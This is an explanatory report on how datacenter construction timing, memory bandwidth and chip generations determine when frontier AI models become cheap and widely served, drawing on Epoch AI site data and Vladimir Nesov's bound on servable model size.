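# How the timing of datacenter construction affects when frontier-level AI models become cheap and widely available

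## What does it mean for a frontier model to be cheap and widely available?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models in datacenters full of specialised chips, then sell access by subscription or by the amount of text processed. For months after finishing a model, a company can lack the hardware to run it for everyone who would want it at a price they would pay. The length of this delay may depend on when datacenter construction brings together enough chips, racks, buildings and electricity, though observers disagree about how much.

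A company's flagship is the strongest model it offers to all its users at ordinary prices, which may be weaker than the strongest model it has. Frontier-level capability means whatever the best model could do on a stated date. That level stays fixed as newer models surpass it, and cheaper models eventually reach it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that the open model Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and well below OpenAI's newest model in spring 2026.

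### How a model runs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with text to predict what comes next. Training is the enormous computation that finds good values for those numbers, and it ends after weeks or months. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Doubling the number of users roughly doubles the amount of inference needed but requires no more training.

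Models process text in tokens, short pieces that in English average somewhat less than a word. Sellers quote prices per million tokens and charge a higher rate for output (the answer and any reasoning the model generates before it) than for input (the request and any attached documents).

Most large models use only a small fraction of their parameters to process each token. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them each time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model of this type with 1 trillion total parameters and 35 billion active ones, meaning those used for a given token. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active. The ratio of total to active parameters, called sparsity, is about 30 for both. The number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic, because each one requires one multiplication and one addition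 per token. The total number determines how much memory the weights occupy, because the next token may go to any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

Ordinary computer memory is too slow for this. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes as vertically stacked memory chips that balance capacity and speed. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and three companies make most of it. A trillion parameters at four bits each fill 500 gigabytes. A single chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks has about 186 gigabytes of HBM, so a model that size has to be spread over several chips that exchange data very quickly. A group of chips linked closely enough to act as one is called a scale-up system. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, has 72 chips that share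 parameters and conversation records over a common set of links. The amount of memory in such a system largely determines how big a model it can serve cheaply.

Those conversation records are the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), which stores intermediate results for every token so far. Without it, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens and grows in proportion to the conversation's length, so one user's 128,000-token coding session needs about 4.5 gigabytes.

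The system handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the input. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can work on all its tokens in parallel. They fetch the weights from memory once and do a great deal of arithmetic with them, so the speed of arithmetic limits this stage. During decode, the system generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chips must fetch the weights and the KV cache again for every new token but do little arithmetic with them, so decode is limited by the speed of memory.

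Epoch AI works through the example of a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. With 400 simultaneous users and hardware running at its rated speed, which real systems do not reach, prefill needs about 400 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of moving data. Decode needs about 1,070 milliseconds of moving data, of which 868 are spent fetching the weights 1,000 times. Fetching the weights would take just as long with only 100 users, and decode would still need about 920 milliseconds, so serving four times as many users takes only 16 percent more time. Sharing each fetch among many users is called batching, and cheap serving depends on it. A model that only just fits into memory leaves little room for users' KV caches, so fewer users share each fetch and every token costs more.

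A count of arithmetic operations is therefore also a poor guide to serving capacity, the number of tokens per second a fleet of chips can produce. Serving capacity is meaningful only for a specified model, conversation length and speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for agentic work (long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in the past year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

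### Three meanings of "cheap"

The most visible price is the list price of the current flagship. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, also down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. At these rates, a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 10.4 cents. If OpenAI has kept the KV cache for 7,000 of those input tokens from an earlier request, they cost $0.40 per million instead of $8, and the total drops to about 5 cents, excluding the cache storage fee.

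A model's list price is different from its cost of production. Prices vary with speed: Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast as usual, while OpenAI discounts background requests that can wait some hours by 30 to 40 percent. Margins also differ between sellers. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's models had a gross margin of about 50 percent in the spring of 2026 and that Kimi K2.6 sold close to cost. Prices also vary widely within a company's range. An earlier OpenAI price list had GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, and GPT-6 Astra at a hundred times as much.

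A different measure is the price of a fixed level of capability, which is what a buyer must pay today for the ability that was the best available on some earlier date, from whichever model now supplies it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of text. With capability, speed and a few other characteristics held constant, the price fell by 71 percent a year. Sellers seldom changed the price of a version already on sale, and the fall came from new versions that offered more capability per dollar. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, which suggests that they took much of the gain as better models.

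The cost of finishing a task depends on the number of tokens the model uses as well as the price of each token. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it kept the $10 and $50 rates and cut the charge for cached input by 75 percent. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, found that the average task in its test suite cost 20 percent more, $3.76 instead of $3.14, because the new model at its highest effort setting produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as cheaper per task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries.

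*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured cost in this fuller way, multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. A given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models on those benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. The best model can cost far more to use than a somewhat weaker one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on one set of business tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03 and scored 12 points lower.

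### Three kinds of availability

A model may be affordable and still hard to get. To be widely available, it must first have a price that most people can pay, and for the general public that usually means a monthly subscription or free access rather than a rate per million tokens. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 for its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users, all of whom pay, and recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. By the definition above, Opus 5.5 is the better candidate for the company's flagship.

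Usage limits can matter more than price. A subscription that allows ten questions a day to the best model lets a person try it, but that is too few to run a business on. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced quotas during peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* reports that, under the launch terms, Pro, Max and Team plans included Fable 5 only until June 22, 2026. After that, subscribers were to need separate usage credits, even though the subscription price would stay the same.

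Availability also depends on permission. Fable 5.2 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.2, but Fable's safeguards automatically send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic for fuller access. OpenAI similarly requires approval for its Daybreak cybersecurity programme and even for a version of Astra configured for legal work. New datacenters can lower prices or loosen quotas, but they don't help applicants whom the company rejects.

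### The claim about construction timing

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, states most clearly the idea that datacenter construction determines when access becomes cheap. He argues that a company can train a large model on the first part of a new hardware generation, but can offer that model as a flagship only when most of that generation is installed.

Training a frontier model is a single job that a fraction of the new machines can do, but the number of machines needed to serve it grows with the number of users. A fraction is not enough for a company with hundreds of millions of users. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* describes this shortage in late 2025. Nvidia's 72-chip racks, with 14 to 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory each, were already running in some places, but there were too few to serve a very large model to everyone. The older eight-chip servers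 were plentiful but had only 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes each. Nesov estimated that the largest flagship models of the day needed high hundreds of megawatts of suitable systems, or more. A company without enough racks can charge a high price for the big model, ration it, or keep a smaller model as its flagship until more racks arrive.

The claim applies only to models too large to serve economically on older hardware. Developers don't have to wait for new hardware to release a model that runs well on existing machines. The claim is also only about when a large model can become a flagship. The price of that level of ability may keep falling for years afterwards for other reasons.

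Three other explanations compete with it. The first is software efficiency. Better methods of training and serving let smaller models match older, larger ones on existing hardware, and Gundlach and colleagues credit such progress with the largest part of the fall in prices over 2024 and 2025. The second is competition, where sellers charge well above cost until a rival offers something as good for less. The third is that a company has the capacity to serve a model widely but chooses not to, whether for safety or for commercial advantage. More than one of these explanations can hold at once, and it is hard to tell which was the binding constraint in a given case.

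### From announcement to price list

Between a new chip and a new price lie five steps.

1. A designer such as Nvidia or Google announces the chip. Volume production still has to follow, and it can go no faster than the slowest supplier. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and Epoch AI judges that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on output in late 2025.

2. The first racks start working. Cloud companies announce access, and an AI developer can begin to train or test models on the new machines. News coverage tends to date a hardware generation from this point, although most of it does not yet exist.

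3. Builders install the bulk of the generation across many sites. Factories and construction crews cannot deliver everything at once, so this takes much longer than getting the first racks to run. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

4. The developer assigns capacity to serving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides developers' computing capacity among research, training and inference, and a cluster that spends its first months training the next model adds nothing to what the public can use.

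5. The company changes its prices and limits, or leaves them alone. Extra capacity can go into a lower price, a looser quota, a larger flagship or a better margin. A price can also go up: OpenAI has already set March 1, 2027 as the day on which the rate for its Ultrafast service doubles.

Nesov claims that the decisive wait is between getting the first racks working and installing most of the others. A company that holds a model back adds delay at the last two steps, when the machines are already running, and competition mainly affects the last step. Gains in software efficiency can bypass the sequence because they get more out of machines installed years ago.

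## How long does it take to build a cluster large enough to serve millions of people?

Construction records from 2023 to 2026 give a rough measure of the wait that Nesov considers decisive. At five of the largest American sites, the first buildings began operating 8 to 33 months after crews started clearing land. Three of those sites have since reached one gigawatt, which took another 8 to 13 months.

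A gigawatt is enough electricity for about a million American homes, and slightly more than the high hundreds of megawatts that Nesov thought the largest flagship models of late 2025 needed. A company can spread that capacity over several sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that a model takes far longer to process a request than the data take to cross the globe, so developers can build where electricity is easy to get, even far from their users.

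### The stages of construction

Developers need permits before they can build. American local authorities typically require air quality, water and building permits. The air permit covers the backup diesel generators. Developers can start on this paperwork before they have raised the money.

Clearing the land and building the first shell takes most of a year. At Shackelford, a Texas site intended for OpenAI, crews began clearing land in August 2025. They had just started the first building's steel frame in mid-January 2026 and were putting on its roof in mid-April, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). A determined builder can work quickly, as at OpenAI's older site in Abilene, 20 kilometres away. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer, Crusoe, started vertical construction there in September 2024,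 employed thousands of people around the clock, and announced 12 months later that two buildings were running.

The electricity supply is built at the same time as the buildings and can take longer. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Abilene's first two buildings could run on a 200-megawatt substation that dated from 2022, but the full campus needed a one-gigawatt substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) avoided the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, along with batteries. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1,300 megawatts.

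Crews then install the cooling equipment and racks, and engineers test everything together. At Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, one building had all its mechanical equipment installed by mid-February 2026, but Epoch AI judged that it was still being tested in mid-May and dates its opening to June. Racks can go in quickly once a hall is ready. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering GB200 racks there in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to install 50,000 chips in the first building. Later buildings at Abilene looked finished from above in March 2026, but few cars were parked beside them, and a month later Oracle still reported capacity for only the first two buildings.

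### How Epoch AI dates a site

Companies publish little about when they build, so most construction dates come from satellite images and permits. For each site, Epoch AI records when land clearing or construction is first visible, when a building first shows signs of operating, and when the whole site's power capacity passes one gigawatt.

The second milestone is the hardest to see because racks sit indoors. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days (about five months) after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until that equipment appears. The default looks optimistic for the biggest sites. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, one building had a complete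 roof in May 2025 and another in September, and Epoch AI dates their openings about seven and six months later, respectively. One building at Abilene took about eight months. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when its chips come online.

Power estimates depend on the cooling equipment, which is usually visible because it has to sit outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, that predicts a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

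IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. If the number of chips is known, Epoch AI can make a more reliable estimate by multiplying that number by the power each chip's server draws.

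About 80 percent of the IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Using several independent sources narrows the range. For Abilene, six estimates ran from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its opening dates to be right within three months for record-setting sites and within six months for other sites.

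### Build times at five sites

The table shows Epoch AI's dates for three sites that have passed one gigawatt of facility power and two that have not. The last column applies Epoch's usual ratios to its estimates of IT power.

| Site | Land clearing began | First buildings operating | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025, after 16 months | March 2026, after 25 months |
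| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | October 2025, after 8 months | June 2026, after 15 months |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025, after 16 months | November 2026, after 29 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | April 2023 | October 2025, after 30 months | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | April 2026, after 33 months | Not reached |

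xAI built Colossus 2 exceptionally quickly, partly because it started with an existing building. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months at large clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis also thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power at 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June, so growing from there to nearly a gigawatt took about eight months.

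A build time also depends on the start date used. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) counts from February 2024, when land was first cleared. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives September 2024 as the start and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's date for the same seven buildings, June 2025, is cautious because all their roofs had been complete for over five months by then.

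The Fairwater sites show that early land clearing doesn't guarantee an early opening. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase in Wisconsin in January 2025 and has since replaced the original design for part of the site with a nine-building one. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now projects completion in the second quarter of 2028, compared with the September 2027 date Epoch AI expected in November 2025.

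### Did five sites reach a gigawatt in 2026?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would probably pass one gigawatt during 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Fairwater Atlanta in March (a borderline case), Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first with about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 second with 946 and Abilene third with 824. It would be easy to conclude that only one site had made it. But the forecast was for facility power, which includes cooling, and the November figures are for IT power. By the end of the month Epoch AI had also raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which made it the largest. Converting the newest figures to facility power gives a better result for the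 forecast:

| Site | Forecast month | IT power, late November 2026 | Approximate facility power | Passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | March |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March | 636 MW | 760 to 890 MW | No |
| Prometheus | May | 676 MW | 810 to 950 MW | No |
| Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | November |

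Three of the five reached the threshold, two to four months late. Abilene is the least certain of the three. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) infers from the pace of earlier buildings that the last two opened around November 1. Without those two, the site would have less than 900 megawatts of facility power. The other two sites are close enough to the threshold that an ordinary estimation error could put either above it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) treats that site's current capacity as its full planned size, so the original forecast may have overestimated the size of the project rather than the speed of construction.

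A forecast made up to nine months ahead, with the buildings already under construction, was off by about three months. That error is modest, but it is enough to move a model launch or a price cut from one quarter to the next.

Sites also rank differently by power than by computing, and neither ranking measures serving capacity. Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak arithmetic speed. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has about 818,000 H100-equivalents to Abilene's 1,019,000, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. Because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months in computing but every ten months in power.

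### The cost of a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a datacenter costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land. Its current method gives $38 billion ($26 billion and $12 billion) per gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI takes to be 1.14 times the power of the AI servers alone. The change of unit accounts for the lower figure, since $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion. Both estimates come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

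At these rates, New Carlisle has cost about $39 billion so far. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two thirds of that, so an owner who buys them long before the hall has power and cooling ties up most of the money in idle machines. Companies therefore have a strong reason to order hardware building by building.

### Why a generation arrives over one to two years

Nvidia released its GB200 racks in 2024. The first ones reached Abilene in June 2025, and about 110,000 GB200 chips began operating at Colossus 2 that October. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of facility power in June 2026, by which time most of its chips were GB300s, an updated version of the same generation. Abilene followed in about November. New Carlisle reached a gigawatt earlier, but with Amazon's own chips. The first gigawatt site of this Nvidia generation therefore came roughly a year after the first racks reached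 Abilene, and about two years after the 2024 release. Abilene itself was completed 17 months after its first racks arrived.

Much of the delay comes from builders finishing a campus in stages, because each new group of buildings needs its own cooling, racks and share of the electricity supply. Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings of about 103 megawatts of IT power each. The first opened in September 2025 and the second in December, then two in May 2026, two in September and two in November. With only the first building, OpenAI had an eighth of the campus, well short of what Nesov thinks a very large flagship model needs.

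The same thing happens across the industry. Chip factories work continuously and sell to many customers, so a company that wants half a million new chips competes with every other buyer for each month's output. Epoch AI assumes that a chip then takes about three months to get from sale to operation. Some sites open with the first chips of a generation and others with the last. Microsoft's Wisconsin site opened six months after the one near Atlanta, and Epoch AI estimates that both use Nvidia's B200, the chip in the GB200 racks. Developers are already preparing buildings such as Shackelford for the next generation, so the end of one buildout overlaps with the start of another.

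### Why companies don't order everything early

Epoch AI has explained why AI developers that expect to need a gigawatt of computing capacity in three years generally don't order it now, or order ten gigawatts, even if large models would otherwise have to wait for hardware.

Its argument starts from lead time, the time between planning a new model and deploying it. Renting up to $30 million worth of chips involves almost no wait. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment requires a new datacenter, which takes one to two years to build. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large datacenter with its own power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, existing chip factories would no longer be enough, and building a new one takes four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the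 lead time.

Investors also don't know how much the computing will earn. An overestimate at a thousand times today's scale would be ruinous, so they prefer to expand perhaps tenfold, sell the products and check the revenue before deciding on the next step. But each step takes longer than the last, so investors wait longer for this information and growth slows. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

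The forecast covers a company's total stock of computing. Epoch AI notes that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of that stock. That would leave a smaller share for other uses, including serving, so a slowdown in the stock's growth could affect the public's access before it affected the frontier.

Abilene and New Carlisle each cost over $30 billion and took 25 to 29 months to reach a gigawatt, which fits the estimate of two to three years, but Colossus 2 cost more than Abilene and took 15 months. Epoch AI had anticipated such exceptions because xAI completed the first Colossus in 122 days, and it says each tenfold increase in scale might add as little as four months to construction time. The computing capacity of the largest single site was still growing 3.3-fold a year in mid-2026, though Epoch AI expects no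 site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

Money has not yet been the main obstacle. Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Its analysts also found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If that continues, the companies will depend more on lenders and shareholders, who will want evidence of returns. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* likewise expects the pace of construction to depend on market sentiment about returns. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.)

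Uncertainty about demand may matter even more to the suppliers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that, at their usual margins, makers of copper wire, turbines, transformers and switchgear can recover the cost of a new factory only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. So even an AI company that is sure of its own needs can find that nobody has built the factories to supply it.

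### The bottlenecks in late 2026

An IEA report of November 2026 found that power production and distribution were barely keeping up with the rapid growth of AI datacenters, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Morales calls power grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck, and puts the projected capacity of 93 large "AI factories" at around 50 gigawatts.

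A shortage of chips limits how many racks manufacturers can deliver, and a shortage of grid connections and power equipment limits how many working halls there are to put them in. Relieving one shortage may do little until the other eases. Developers can generate their own electricity, as xAI did, and Cleanview counts 6.8 gigawatts of such plants under construction for OpenAI's Stargate sites. But these developers still have to buy turbines and switchgear from the same suppliers.

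## Why does the installed hardware decide how large a model can be served cheaply?

Two datacenters that draw the same amount of power can suit very different models. A gigawatt of eight-chip servers can serve a one-trillion-parameter model to a great many people, but it is poorly suited to a ten-trillion-parameter one, because each server's memory can hold only a small part of the model. Nesov has estimated how large a model each generation of hardware can serve at a comfortable speed.

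Readers can check the hardware figures in this calculation against published specifications, but the model figures are much less certain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their models' parameter counts, so every size given below for one of those models is inferred from prices, speeds, training budgets or rumour.

### How long it takes to read the memory

During decode, reading the weights and KV caches usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that this holds for a model resembling DeepSeek-V3.2 with 64 conversations at once, even on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which can do only about an eighth as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as an H100.

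Dividing a chip's memory capacity by its memory speed gives the time needed to read all of its memory once. Nvidia lists 13.4 terabytes and 576 terabytes per second for a GB200 rack, so a full read takes 23 milliseconds. The rack takes no longer than a single chip would, because all 72 chips read their own memory at the same time.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and used to work on Google's TPU chips, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the time a chip takes to read all of its high-bandwidth memory has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of that memory. Operators tend to produce a new batch of tokens at about the same interval, because waiting twice as long would only give the chips time to read the same weights and caches twice.

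### Two ways to divide a model

Engineers have to divide a model that is too large for one scale-up system, and they can cut it by experts or by layers.

Expert parallelism splits a model by putting different experts on different chips. A token passes through dozens of layers in sequence, and in each layer any chip may have to send data to any other. This works well inside a rack, where connections are faster. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 900 gigabytes per second for each chip within the rack, but only a 400-gigabit network card (50 gigabytes per second) for reaching other racks, which is 18 times slower. Pope puts the typical difference at eight times. If engineers spread the experts over two racks, about half the traffic would use the slow connection.

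Pipelining splits the model by layers. One rack runs the early layers and passes its results to the next rack, which runs the later ones. Data cross between racks only once per stage, so the slow connection is good enough. But the racks handle a given token one after another, so their reading times add up. Nesov assumes that companies keep each layer's experts within one scale-up system and spread the layers across a few systems in sequence.

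### Nesov's bound

Suppose the line has N systems. Weights fill half of each system's memory and KV caches fill the other half. Let T be the time needed to read the full memory.

At each system, reading the weights takes T/2. To keep every system busy, the operator runs N groups of users at once, each at a different point in the line. A system therefore reads only one group's caches at a time, which takes T/2N. For the whole line:

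time per pass = N × (T/2 + T/2N) = (N + 1) × T/2

The time allowed for each pass depends on how slow an answer people will tolerate. Nesov targets 80 tokens per second and assumes that each pass yields three tokens through multi-token prediction. In this method, a small extra module guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them together. The target then requires about 27 passes per second, which allows 37.5 milliseconds for each, so N + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T.

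Nesov uses 24 milliseconds for GB200. That makes N + 1 at most 3.1, so the line can have two racks, and a pass takes 36 milliseconds. Two racks have about 27 terabytes of memory. Half of that holds weights, which is enough for about 27 trillion parameters at four bits (half a byte) each. Under these assumptions, a system can hold as many trillions of parameters as it has terabytes of memory, or half as many at eight bits per parameter.

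The table applies the same steps to five generations, with reading times calculated from Nvidia's specifications. Nesov assigns each system to the year after its release, assuming that companies have installed enough of it by then.

| System | Year | Memory per system | Time to read it | Systems in line | Largest 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
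| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 29 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 13.4 TB | 23 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 35 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20.7 TB | 15 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

Nesov gives slightly different reading times, 20 milliseconds for H100 and 13 for Rubin, but they lead to the same bounds. With Nvidia's current figures for Rubin, four racks take exactly 37.5 milliseconds, which is all the available time.

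GB300's bound in the table is lower than GB200's, even though GB300 is newer and has more memory. Nvidia gave it about 50% more memory than GB200 but the same memory bandwidth, so reading all of the memory takes longer, and using a second rack exceeds the time limit. Two GB300 racks would still generate about 58 tokens per second. A company that accepts that speed could serve a model with 40 trillion parameters, so the bound is much less strict than it appears in the table.

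Pipelining also produces fewer tokens per chip than a single larger system would. With two GB200 racks in a line, each group of users receives its next tokens every 36 milliseconds. One larger system with the same number of chips and the same total memory would read all of that memory in 24 milliseconds and serve both groups at once, producing 1.5 times as many tokens. A single system equivalent to a line of four racks would produce 2.5 times as many. Pope made a similar point to Patel about why large scale-up systems matter. Pipelining can already provide enough memory to hold the weights, he said, but only chips in the same system can read them in parallel.

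Some of Nesov's assumptions are generous. DeepSeek found that multi-token prediction made its V3 model 1.8 times as fast in practice (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also assumed about 1.8 tokens per pass when testing a GB200 rack. At that rate, two GB200 racks would generate about 50 tokens per second instead of 80, and the bound for Rubin would fall from four racks to two, or about 41 trillion parameters. The formula also omits the time data takes to travel between racks. Pope guesses that each hop takes a few milliseconds, though he says he could be wrong by a factor of ten. The GB200 example has only 1.5 milliseconds to spare. Nesov expects real speeds nearer 60 tokens per second.

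The dates are also optimistic. No site built mainly with GB200-generation chips reached a gigawatt until June 2026, so for a company with hundreds of millions of users, the GB200 row fits 2026 better than 2025.

### Why 2024 was the tightest year

Small servers hold a company back only if it would otherwise have built a larger model. Nesov estimates the size that companies would have preferred from the computation they could spend on training, using a standard approximation:

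training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

He takes 120 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio for a model with a sparsity of 8. For the models of 2024, he assumes three months of training on 32,000 H100 chips, or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The best use of that budget would be a model with 530 billion active parameters trained on 64 trillion tokens. At a sparsity of 8, that model would have 4.2 trillion parameters in total.

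| Year of model | Training operations | Preferred total size | Bound from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |

In 2024 the preferred model was more than three times too large to serve cheaply. Training budgets had grown tenfold in a year because developers can train on thousands of small servers at once, but Nvidia still linked only eight chips closely enough for serving. According to Nvidia's datasheet, its H200 upgrade had 76 percent more memory than the H100, but that memory was only 43 percent faster. Even with a lower speed target, two H200 servers in a line could serve a model of only 2.3 trillion parameters, about half the preferred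 size, at 68 tokens per second. A developer could train a smaller model on more text, or accept that the larger one would be slow and expensive to serve.

As an outside observer, Patel noticed the same pause. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and was rumoured to have more than a trillion parameters, but he thought significantly larger models had appeared only in the six months before his conversation with Pope. He suggested that companies had been waiting for racks with enough memory. Pope agreed that larger scale-up systems had helped greatly, but he couldn't separate their effect from improvements in model design and training data.

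### GPT-4.5, a model ahead of its hardware

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before many GB200 racks were available. Nesov guesses that it had around 7.2 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes at four bits each. The best hardware OpenAI might have had in quantity was the eight-chip B200 server, with 1.53 terabytes of memory. Five of these servers in a line would hold the model, and the weights would fill 47 percent of their memory. Each pass would then spend about 56 milliseconds reading weights and 12 milliseconds reading caches. Even with three tokens per pass, the model could generate at most about 44 tokens per second. Nesov adds that if GPT-4.5 ran faster than this, it was probably smaller than he thinks.

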